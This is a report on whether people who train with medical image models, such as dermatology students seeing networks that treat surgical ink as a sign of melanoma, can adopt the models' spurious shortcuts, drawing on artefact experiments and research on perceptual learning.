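# Can people who learn alongside AI pick up its spurious shortcuts?

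## The question and what would count as an answer

Medical image models are computer programs that learn to recognise disease from large collections of pictures with known diagnoses. Doctors and students increasingly work with them in dermatology, radiology and other specialties that depend on looking closely. Some models base a diagnosis on features unrelated to the disease, such as surgical pen marks beside a mole. Computer scientists have long studied these shortcuts as a fault in the models, but whether people who learn alongside the models can pick them up is a newer question. It matters for safety because the usual protection against a model's mistakes is a person who checks its answers, and someone who has picked up the same shortcuts is poorly placed to catch those mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act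 requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas.

Suppose a medical student is learning to tell dangerous moles from harmless ones. She studies several hundred photographs, each shown with a model's diagnosis. The model tends to label a mole as melanoma when there is violet surgical ink next to it, whether or not it is melanoma. Some weeks later she sees patients without the model, and one of them has an ordinary mole that a colleague has circled in pen. Is she more suspicious of that mole than she would be without the ink?

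The student is invented, but the model has a real counterpart. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues studied a network approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), ink markings on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles.

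Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. A nevus (plural nevi) is an ordinary mole, a harmless growth of the same kind of cell. Doctors often tell the two apart by dermoscopy, which means examining the skin through a lit magnifying lens. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a person or model calls melanoma, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that they call harmless. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, covers one network that reached a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 91.4%. Given 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 nevi, it would correctly identify 926 of the melanomas and mistake 86 of the nevi for melanomas.

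Suppose 100 of those harmless moles have ink beside them and the network flags every one. False alarms rise to about 177, and specificity drops to roughly 82%. Sensitivity does not fall and may rise slightly, because the network also flags any melanoma with ink beside it. The drop in specificity therefore depends on how many harmless moles in the test have ink beside them, and if none do, both numbers look fine.

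Ink in this example is a confounded cue, a feature that occurs with a diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The rule "ink means melanoma" is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on such a cue and fails where the cue and the disease no longer occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes.

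A learner could have earned full marks on the original layout by using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no score on similar pictures can show which rule it used. Distinguishing the rules requires changing the pictures so that each rule gives a different answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this kind of comparison among the ways to detect a shortcut. The same holds for living learners. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, based on one researcher's recollection, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint. A student who scores well on photographs from the same collection she trained on may likewise be relying on the moles, the ink or some mixture of the two.

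### Following, repeating and adopting

A faulty model can mislead a person in at least three ways, and evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice while the advice is present. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of each gap is presumably due to help from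 the correct suggestions, but the wrong ones clearly misled radiologists. The experiment does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the next mammogram without a suggestion.

Bias inheritance means repeating a model's systematic errors after one stops using the model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found it in people who had sorted simulated tissue samples with the help of an AI that always erred on one type of sample. Participants kept making that error after the AI was turned off. They had been told to judge each sample by its proportion of dark and light cells, and the AI's errors fell on one particular proportion. They learned to give the wrong answer for samples with that proportion, but no irrelevant feature, such as ink, was involved.

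People adopt a cue when they rely on it to make a judgment, whether or not they are aware of it. For example, a student who has adopted ink as a sign of melanoma would call a harmless mole dangerous because of the ink, but harmless if someone wiped the ink off.

The closest thing to a case from a working clinic comes from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, where the change seems to have been for the better. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who reads kidney ultrasounds of children with hydronephrosis, a condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. She also oversaw a model that predicted how severe each case was. The model was in a silent trial, meaning it ran on real patients without informing their care. Over time, Rickard found that she could anticipate how it would classify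 a scan. The share of children she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58% over three years.

Her colleagues, led by Jethro Kwong, named the effect induced belief revision. It is a change in a clinician's own judgement that comes from repeated exposure to a model's inputs and outputs, or from collecting and labelling the data behind the model. In their 2026 paper, Vicente and Matute report that the team believed clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. The team may well be right, and the case makes cue adoption plausible. But the hospital's account names no feature to which Rickard came to give more weight, and three years of reading ultrasounds would change most people's judgement with or without a model.

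### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Writers on medical education sort the dangers differently, by what happens to a clinician's skill. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defines deskilling as the loss of skills a person already had, never-skilling as "failure to develop essential competencies" and mis-skilling as "reinforcement of incorrect behavior due to AI errors or bias". A dermatologist who can no longer read moles well after years of leaving it to a model is an example of deskilling. A student who never learned to judge a mole's border and colour, because an answer was always on the screen, is an example of never-skilling. A student who has learned from a model to treat ink near a mole as a warning sign is an example of mis-skilling.

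The three terms are older than the review, which cites an earlier source for them. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, credits Berzin and Topol with introducing them together. Their *Lancet* article defines all three, as the extract in Pakenham-Walsh's post *The Lancet: Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) shows, but it came out in October 2025, about two months after the review.

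In May 2026, Ke, Jin, Ong and colleagues made never-skilling the main subject of a perspective article in *Nature Medicine*, *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*. According to Bell's summary in *Never-Skilling*, they associate deskilling with experienced clinicians and mis-skilling with trainees who absorb a model's errors and biases as fact. They use "false proficiency" for competence that lasts only while the AI is available. Bell stresses that they present never-skilling as a risk model, without long-term studies of clinical trainees to confirm it. Cottingham (2026), who interviewed one of the team, likewise found several papers warning of these dangers but little data, as reported in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*.

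Mis-skilling is the term closest to the student's case, but people use it loosely. Abdulnour and colleagues define it in terms of reinforcement, which could mean strengthening an existing bad habit. *From authoring to editing*, a later article on AI-written clinical notes, restates their definition as trainees unconsciously adopting a model's errors "as their own", which is a stronger claim. Greengrass says mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and cites clinicians who abandon a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice. That is evidence only of automation bias unless someone shows that the clinicians keep making the mistake without the advice.

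In this report, mis-skilling means learning an AI system's errors or biases as if they were correct practice. Even read strictly, the term covers both a person who repeats a model's errors and a person who has adopted the cue behind them, so evidence of mis-skilling leaves open whether anyone has adopted a cue.

### Four links

For the student to end up distrusting inked moles because of the model, four things have to be true.

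1. The model relies on the cue. If its scores stay the same when ink appears beside a mole, there is no shortcut to pass on.
2. Something the student sees carries the cue's influence. This could be the model's verdict, a percentage, or a heat map, which is a picture laid over the photograph to show the regions that most influenced the output. A model can have a strong preference for ink and teach nobody anything about it, if none of the moles in the student's course have ink beside them.
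3. The student gives the cue more weight than she did before. She might see the model's odd verdicts and shrug them off, or learn from biopsy results that the inked moles were mostly harmless. The biopsy result is then her teaching signal, the thing that tells her what the right answer was, and it contradicts the model.
4. The change lasts when the model is off, and extends to moles she has never seen.

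The process stops if any step fails. Much of the relevant research tests one step at a time, often with different people and different pictures, so it is easy to combine the findings into a sequence that nobody has observed from start to finish.

The third link needs a measurement that separates the weight a student gives to the cue from everything else that changes as she learns. One way is to show her harmless moles in two versions, with ink and without, and count how often she calls each version melanoma. The difference between the two rates is the weight she gives to ink. Suppose, with made-up figures, that before training she calls 12% of the inked versions and 10% of the clean ones melanoma, a difference of 2 percentage points, and that afterwards she does so for 30% and 15%, a difference of 15 points. The rise on the clean versions is due to her becoming more suspicious of moles in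 general, and the weight she gives to ink has grown by 13 points on top of that.

Even those 13 points can't all be attributed to the model. Surgeons tend to mark the moles they mean to remove, so ink and melanoma may go together in the photographs, and students could learn the association from the photographs and biopsy results without AI. A second group of students therefore has to train on the same photographs without the model. If the weight that group gives to ink grows by 4 points, the model's share is about 9.

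### Why the model has to be off

Quite different students would give the same answers if we just watched them work with the model and checked whether they called inked moles melanoma. The table shows what three of these students would do with harmless moles.

| What the student has taken from the model | Model on | Model off, inked moles from the course | Model off, new moles shown with and without ink |
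|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; she copies its verdicts | Calls inked moles melanoma | Calls them harmless | Ink makes no difference |
| Its verdicts on particular moles, which she remembers | Calls inked moles melanoma | Calls them melanoma | Ink makes no difference |
| Ink as a sign of melanoma | Calls inked moles melanoma | Calls them melanoma | Calls more of them melanoma when ink is there |

While the model is on, all three look alike. An observer cannot tell whether the student's own judgement has changed (the third link) or what she would do alone (the fourth). Even a student who classifies every mole correctly with the model's help may have learned a great deal or very little.

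Researchers who study how people learn physical skills met this problem long ago. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles*, an article on training workers to lift safely, explains that learning cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from performance. Feedback counts as having taught something only if the improvement persists after the feedback stops. Sometimes performance drops at that point because learners had come to depend on the feedback instead of the information in the task itself, which the field calls the guidance effect. Greengrass makes much the same argument about clinical reasoning, where help from an AI may remove the effort people need to retain what they learn.

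Switching the model off is necessary but not enough, because a test straight after practice can pick up a temporary effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* describes two better designs. A retention test comes after a rest, usually of a few hours or days, so that temporary effects can fade. A transfer test asks the learner to use the skill in a different situation. The student with the moles would take an unaided test some days after her last session with the model, on moles from new patients, each shown with and without ink. Classmates who learned from the same photographs but never saw the model's verdicts would take the same test.

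## How a model comes to treat surgical ink as a sign of melanoma

Dermatologists often mark a lesion (any abnormal spot or growth on the skin) with a blue or violet pen before a biopsy. They mark the ones that worry them, so melanomas are more common among marked lesions than unmarked ones. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this habit as the reason ink can work as a shortcut. If someone adds a photograph of the marked skin to an archive, the ink is stored with the diagnosis. The ink is evidence that a doctor was suspicious, and doctors' suspicions are often right, but it adds no information about the tissue itself.

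In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 photographs, 200 show melanomas and 800 show nevi. Doctors had marked 120 of the melanomas and 80 of the nevi with ink. Melanoma therefore appears in 120 of the 200 photographs with ink (60%) and 80 of the 800 without it (10%). A program that called every lesion harmless would be right 800 times. A program that ignored the lesion itself, and answered melanoma if there was ink and harmless otherwise, would be right 840 times.

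Training pushes a model towards the ink for the same reason. The models are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. During training, the network gives each photograph a probability of melanoma, and a procedure changes the settings to reduce a penalty. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. A network that gives every photograph a 20% probability of melanoma has an average penalty of 0.50. If it instead gives 60% when there is ink and 10% when there is none, the average falls to 0.39. The reduction counts the same in training as one that came from the shape of the mole's border.

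A real network also learns from the moles themselves, but ink still adds information if some moles are hard to diagnose. In the invented archive, 60% of melanomas and 10% of nevi have ink beside them, so ink multiplies the odds of melanoma by six (assuming that, within each diagnosis, doctors mark easy and hard cases equally often). If a mole's appearance alone puts the chance of melanoma at 30%, the chance becomes 72% with ink and 16% without it. If the mole looks almost certainly harmless, with a 1% chance of melanoma, ink raises that chance to only about 6%. The ink therefore matters most for doubtful moles, which are also the ones where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

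Developers commonly test a network on photographs that they set aside from the same archive, where the shortcut still improves its score.

Suppose the network is then used in a clinic where a nurse marks every second mole to help the photographer keep track. The clinic also has 200 melanomas and 800 nevi, but half of each have ink beside them, so the chance of melanoma is 20% with or without ink. The program that looks only for ink catches 100 melanomas and raises 400 false alarms here, whereas in the archive it caught 120 and raised 80. A network that still answers 60% for moles with ink and 10% for those without has an average penalty of 0.69, which is worse than if it ignored the photographs and answered 20% every time.

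### Shortcuts before ink

Researchers had already described this problem under many names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped these cases as shortcut learning and traced them to two sources. The first is the data. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to identify cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. The second is training that only requires a network to tell categories apart, which lets it rely on any feature that separates them. A network that relies on texture, for example, classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that larger datasets do not solve the problem, because they have systematic biases too.

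One of their medical examples is pneumonia on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks carried over from one hospital system to another. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network that did well on scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token in that hospital's scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess, even though the token, like the ink, reflected the patient's circumstances and not the disease.

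### Ink and scale bars on the same moles

The invented archive shows only that a network could gain from using ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues tested a real network, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, by comparing its results on the same lesions with and without ink. They photographed 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas), then applied a gentian violet surgical marker and photographed them again. For a third set, they cropped the images by hand so that the markings were gone and the lesion filled more of the picture.

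| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi called melanoma, of 107 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The share of harmless moles that the network called melanoma rose from about 16% to 54% after the moles were marked with surgical ink. The network also caught one more melanoma. The moles were the same before and after, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. Heat maps also linked the blue markings to the false alarms.

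The area under the curve is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen nevus. It fell only a little, presumably because every lesion in the marked set had ink. Scores went up for both nevi and melanomas, which left their order mostly intact, but many nevi now crossed the threshold for a diagnosis of melanoma. If only some lesions had ink, the order would probably change more, since marked nevi could score higher than unmarked melanomas.

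Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. That fits the arithmetic above, but the experiment did not test it. The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret than those for the marked ones, because cropping removed the surrounding skin along with the ink. The network made fewer false alarms on the cropped images than on the unmarked photographs, so either something other than ink contributed to its mistakes or it did better with a closer view.

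For their next experiment, reported in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues again used 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, but this time they added the unwanted feature by computer. The feature was a scale bar, a small ruler that many dermoscopy systems put in the picture to show the size of the lesion. The researchers laid six bars from different manufacturers over the images, one at a time, so that nothing else about a photograph changed. They gave all 910 images to Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

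Without a bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. None of the bars changed the sensitivity significantly, but four cut the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified all 107 harmless moles as melanomas. With one of the bars, the area under the curve fell to 0.520, and guessing would give 0.5.

Two of the six bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so the network was evidently reacting to particular designs and not to rulers in general. This affects what a person could learn from it. In a clinic whose camera adds the same bar to every picture, a student would see the network label too many moles as melanoma. She might become more suspicious of moles herself, but without bar-free pictures for comparison, she would be unlikely to connect the false alarms with the bar. She could make that comparison in a clinic that marks only some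 moles with ink.

### What the archives contain

Many skin models learn from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, or ISIC. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found ink in 621 of the 25,331 images in ISIC's 2019 training set and ruler marks in 3,445, or about 14%. Another 9,187 had vignetting, the dark circular border that a dermoscope's lens can leave. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports ruler marks in 20.3% of 19,000 images labelled from the same set. Part of the gap may come from DermArtifactDB's stricter rule, which counted even a single visible graduation mark.

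Such labels are recent. The archives that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues worked with included diagnoses but no record of ink or rulers, so a developer could not easily check whether either was associated with melanoma. The new totals leave out how many of the inked lesions were melanomas, so they do not settle the question. They show ink in about one photograph in 40, compared with one in five in the invented archive, so a network would gain less overall from learning to use it. The network in the ink experiment learned from a much larger collection, where the proportion of inked photographs may have been quite different.

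Ink is only one of the things around a mole that a network can use. *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, by Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, describes an experiment in which Bissoto and colleagues blanked out the central 70% of each image, including the whole lesion. A network using what was left still reached an area under the curve of 0.74, compared with 0.88 for complete images. Nunnari and colleagues did the reverse. When they covered the outer 30% of each of 7,818 ISIC images, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.2%.

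They say the drop may have occurred because the borders contain confounded cues or because the skin around a lesion is of some real help in diagnosis. Their heat maps also tended to highlight healthy skin when the network could identify no malignant features in the lesion. This roughly fits the arithmetic, since surrounding cues matter most when the lesion itself is ambiguous.

### Whether current models still do it

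Recent tests of skin classifiers support the older findings. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) used an image generator to add one artefact at a time to dermoscopic photographs, producing pairs that differed only in the artefact. Across three public collections, the classifiers were most sensitive to ink, rulers and the coloured adhesive patches that some clinics stick beside a lesion. Classifiers trained on whole images still did better than those trained on only the lesion or only the background, so removing the surroundings may make a classifier less accurate.

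Heat maps are weaker evidence. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a method for training skin classifiers, reports that its heat maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of images from HAM10000, a widely used collection. But it also explains that its mapping technique responds strongly to any sharp, high-contrast edge, so the highlighting could mean that the classifier relies on the ruler, or only that the ruler has sharp edges. The paper's remedy was to erase the highlighting from that corner, which cleans up the map but doesn't show what the classifier uses.

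Doctors and students now also have general-purpose models that answer written questions about a picture. Janizek and colleagues examined the open model OpenFlamingo by asking it whether a lesion was benign or malignant and measuring the probability it gave to the word "malignant". They took the 20,000 most common English words and some dermatological terms, and calculated how much the model's internal representation of each one affected that probability. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (kinds of bleeding into the skin) were among the most influential. The photographs that best matched both concepts contained blue or purple ink.

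The researchers then checked the finding by drawing blue and purple dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. On darker skin, the dots raised the model's probability of "malignant" whether or not the prompt included example cases with answers. On lighter skin, they did so only when there were no examples. Janizek and colleagues suspect that ink was distributed differently in the examples for the two groups. A student looking at lighter skin could therefore see ink affect the model's answers in one session and not in the next, depending on whether the prompt included examples. That inconsistency might make the cue harder for the student to pick up, and it would make the fault harder for a tester to find.

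The same method revealed a similar problem with chest X-rays. When the model had to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, one of its top concepts was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. As with ink, the model was responding to signs that a doctor had already been worried about the patient.

OpenFlamingo is small and dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what the leading models do. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine commercial models on colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images. They used software to paint over the lesion in 219 images and asked the models questions such as whether the image showed a polyp. The models had been right on 83% to 89% of the original lesion images, and they still reported the finding on 41% to 62%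 after the lesions were erased.

The models do not seem to have been just agreeing with the question, because none reported findings on blank grey images. On ordinary images without a lesion, they reported one 9% to 31% of the time, well below the rate for the erased images. Leftover traces of the lesion could explain some of the difference, but specialists judged 20 of 36 erasures to be clean, and the models still reported the finding on those 43% of the time. They were probably relying partly on other image features that tend to accompany a lesion, though the experiment does not identify them.

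Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on pictures with and without the lesion, so that the surroundings no longer indicated whether a lesion was present. It reported a lesion in only 9.6% of the images where one had been erased, and was still right on 85% of the originals. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient, it did no better than the model it was built from. A second version, also trained on unedited images, did considerably better on such pairs from another hospital.

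Some of a model's apparent skill with images may come from the accompanying text. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that a panel of open models answered 62.6% of multiple-choice medical image questions correctly with the image and 54.0% from the text alone. The paper cautions that this does not mean the models never use the images. Still, a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model has learned to read a scan.

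This evidence does not show whether the best commercial models of late 2026 rate a mole as more likely to be melanoma when there is ink beside it. Gurram and colleagues used no skin images, and the concept-ranking method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies do not usually give to outsiders. The 2019 experiment needs no such access, so anyone with a surgical pen and suitable photographs could repeat it on a current model.

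## How people learn visual cues, including wrong ones

Students, like neural networks, learn to recognise disease by looking at many pictures and finding out the answers. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, in which practice makes people better at noticing things and telling them apart. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, a study of training with ultrasound images, points out that people often can't describe what they have learned to notice. A dermatology student can memorise the ABCD checklist for melanoma (asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour and a diameter above six millimetres) in a minute. But harmless lesions can have those features too, so she has to look at many moles before she can judge them well.

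Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, trained psychology undergraduates on ten kinds of skin lesion. On each of 500 trials, a student saw two dermoscopic images and clicked on the one she thought matched a given diagnosis. The screen then showed whether she was right and what both lesions were. Before training, the students correctly named 17% of lesions they had not seen, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. After two training sessions, two days apart, they correctly named 73%.

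Training also changed how similar the lesions looked to the students. Before and after training, they rated the similarity of pairs of lesions from 1 to 9, with no diagnoses on the screen. Ratings for pairs with the same diagnosis rose from 5.57 to 6.23, and ratings for pairs with different diagnoses fell from 4.24 to 3.97. Ratings for lesions with similar names, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, fell on average as much as those for other pairs with different diagnoses. This suggests the students weren't simply rating names they remembered, since that should have raised the ratings for similar names. The 73% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers left out three students who had improved too little and gave the final test straight after the last session.

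One common explanation is that practice changes how much weight people give to each feature. They come to give more weight to features that separate one diagnosis from another and less to the rest. Jacoby and Kellman note that image-recognition networks work in broadly the same way, which is a reason to worry about ink. If ink separates the moles a student is told are melanomas from the rest, reweighting alone would lead the student to rely on it more, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

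### Practice with immediate answers

Training with many cases also works for practising doctors. *Improving Skin Cancer Diagnostics Through a Mobile App* (Nervil, Ternov and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial with primary care doctors in Denmark. One group had eight days to work through 500 cases on their phones. For each case, they looked at an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic one, chose a diagnosis and immediately saw the right answer. They then spent eight days off the app before taking a test on 12 new cases.

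Their average score was 66.4%, up from 52.0% before the training. They had spent about two and a half hours on the cases and another 41 minutes reading. The control group, who kept working as usual, did not improve. Fourteen of the 96 doctors in the app group never took the final test, which may have inflated the gain somewhat. Because the test came after a break and used new cases, it is close to the unaided retention test that a study of ink would need. The doctors' scores before training were unrelated to their years of experience with skin lesions, so ordinary practice may have taught them little.

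People can evidently learn to use a visual feature without knowing how the disease produces it. In Ternov, Tolsgaard and colleagues (2023), *Effect of Histopathological Explanations for Dermoscopic Criteria on Learning Curves*, medical students trained on skin cases for eight days, with written descriptions of the features to look for. Half of them also got an explanation of how changes in the tissue produce each feature. The extra explanations made no difference to how fast the students learned or how much they retained. Overall, 78% of the students passed a skin cancer test after an average of 217 minutes of training. Because learners don't need to know what causes a feature, they have one less obstacle to learning a feature that the disease does not produce.

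In the Danish app, the answers came from tissue samples or from the agreement of at least two clinicians. Trainees rarely get such answers on the job. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* explains that radiology residents usually learn by rules, without seeing many scans of the same kind together or getting immediate feedback from a reliable source. A model can give an answer for every case within seconds, so trainees could easily end up learning from its answers by default.

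### When the model supplies the answer

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that one event predicts another. Psychologists have since applied it to people as well. After each case, the rule changes the learner's expectations as follows:

change in V = learning rate × (outcome − summed V)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, such as how strongly ink makes the student with the moles expect melanoma. The outcome is 1 if the answer is melanoma and 0 if it is harmless. Summed V is the total of the associations for all the cues in the picture, and it represents her overall expectation before she hears the answer. The difference in the brackets is her surprise. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each surprise changes V.

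Suppose she sees five harmless moles with ink beside them. Her association between ink and melanoma starts at 0, her learning rate is 0.2, and nothing else in the pictures affects what she expects. If a model supplies the answers and labels all five moles melanoma, her first surprise is 1 and the association rises to 0.2. Her surprise at the second mole is 0.8, which adds 0.16 and brings the association to 0.36. It reaches 0.49 after the third mole, 0.59 after the fourth and 0.67 after the fifth.

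If biopsies instead supply the answers for the same five moles, with the same ink beside them, the outcome is 0 every time. She expected 0, so there is no surprise and the weight she gives the ink stays at 0.

Biopsy results could also weaken her reliance on ink. If, after the model's five answers, she sees five more inked moles with their biopsy results, the strength of the ink cue falls from 0.67 to 0.22. In a clinic, though, a pathologist's report takes days to arrive, a delay the formula doesn't include, and by then she may have forgotten what the mole looked like.

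The word "summed" matters when a mole has more than one cue. Say the student has already learned that a ragged border predicts melanoma, with a V of 0.9. She now sees moles that have both a ragged border and ink, and the model labels them all melanoma. She largely expected that label, so her surprise is only 0.1, and ink gains 0.02 from the first mole. The border gains the same amount, so the next mole surprises her even less. However many of these moles she sees, ink's V never exceeds 0.05. Psychologists use the term blocking for this effect, in which a cue gains little because another cue already predicts the outcome.

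Blocking should help doctors who know the signs of melanoma, but only when those signs explain the model's answer. When the model flags a smooth, evenly coloured mole with ink beside it, nothing about the mole predicts that answer. The experienced doctor is then at least as surprised as the beginner was, and the ink is the obvious explanation. Blocking therefore protects her least against the shortcut's false alarms. Her opinion of the model may protect her, since she can decide that it has made a mistake. The formula has no term for that either, because it assumes that the learner accepts the answer.

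### The same point by counting

The contingency between a cue and an outcome is the difference between how often the outcome occurs with the cue and how often it occurs without it. In the ink experiment by Winkler and colleagues, the same lesions appeared with and without ink, so the share of melanomas was identical in both sets and the contingency between ink and melanoma was zero. But the network classified 54% of the harmless moles as melanoma when they had ink and 16% when they did not, so the contingency between ink and the network's classification of these moles was about 38 percentage points.

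Those moles were all harmless, so a student who learned from their true diagnoses would learn nothing about ink. If she learned from the network's verdicts instead, she could find a real and fairly strong link between ink and the verdict. The learning rule leads to the same number. If the presence of a mole counts as a cue in every picture, then over many of these moles its weight settles at about 0.16 and the weight of ink at about 0.38.

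A student can learn the shortcut even when the answers she is given are accurate. In the invented archive of 1,000 photographs, the contingency between ink and the true diagnosis is 50 points, so she could learn it from biopsy results alone.

### Seeing links that are not there

People are not very good at judging whether a cue is related to an outcome. Judging this properly requires four counts: the cue with the outcome, the cue without it, the outcome without the cue, and neither. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, explain that people rely heavily on the first count, because cases where both things happen are memorable and fit what they already expect. In the invented clinic where a nurse marks every second mole, ink is unrelated to the diagnosis, but 100 melanomas still have ink beside them. A student who mostly remembers those 100 could become convinced that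 ink is a warning sign.

Professionals can learn wrong cues too. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists about a test in which patients draw a person and the clinician looks for signs of the patient's personality or illness in the drawing. Watts and colleagues report that 91% of the clinicians said unusual eyes tended to indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such links.

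The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had assigned the statements so that no feature of the drawings went with any trait, but the students still reported the same links as the clinicians. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) reports that the effect was just as strong when students went through the drawings on three consecutive days, or took as long as they liked over each one.

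Training may not help much either. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham on a widely used personality questionnaire. Undergraduates saw non-existent links for six of ten behaviours, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine.

King and Koehler studied where such links come from. They showed 40 handwriting samples, randomly paired with made-up personality profiles, to people who knew nothing about graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. Participants still saw the links that graphologists claim, such as one between fast writing and impulsiveness. A separate group had rated how close in meaning the words for the handwriting features were to the words for the personality traits. Those ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in how strongly participants thought features and traits went together.

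In a second experiment, King and Koehler built nearly perfect correlations into the book. For some participants, large handwriting went with egotism, as the meaning of the words suggests, and for others it went equally strongly with modesty. Participants rated links on a scale that ran to 4 in either direction. The first group rated the link between large writing and egotism 2.03 on average, but the second rated the link with modesty only 0.45. Even when fast writers in the book were almost always cautious, participants still reported that they were impulsive.

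People can see a link that isn't there if it makes sense to them, and underrate a strong link, or even see it in reverse, if it doesn't. A link between ink and melanoma makes sense because surgeons mark moles they are worried about. A student who knows this might see the link in photographs where there isn't one, even without a model. If she also sees a model flag inked moles, she already has a theory that explains why.

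The handwriting experiments differ from her situation in two ways, though. Participants had 15 minutes to look through the whole book, rather than judging each case and then getting the answer, as users of a training app do. Participants also reported which features went together but never judged the personality of a new writer. A student might likewise tell a researcher that ink is a bad sign and still ignore it when she looks at a mole.

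### Learning the background

Experiments with chest X-rays give more direct evidence about what people pick up while they learn to diagnose. In Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, people with no medical training practised finding lung tumours over four days. On each trial they chose which of two X-rays had a tumour, clicked where they thought it was, and then learned the correct X-ray and location. The largest experiment had 24 participants, who saw each of 60 X-rays 24 times.

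Participants started at chance. By the end of training, they did about as well on new X-rays as someone who is right 64% of the time and favours neither answer. The equivalent figure for the X-rays they had trained with was 72%. Sha and colleagues then cut the tumours out of the images, removed patches of the same size from the healthy X-rays, and asked participants which patients had cancer. Participants still scored the equivalent of 59% on X-rays from the training set, but they had not improved significantly on new X-rays altered in the same way.

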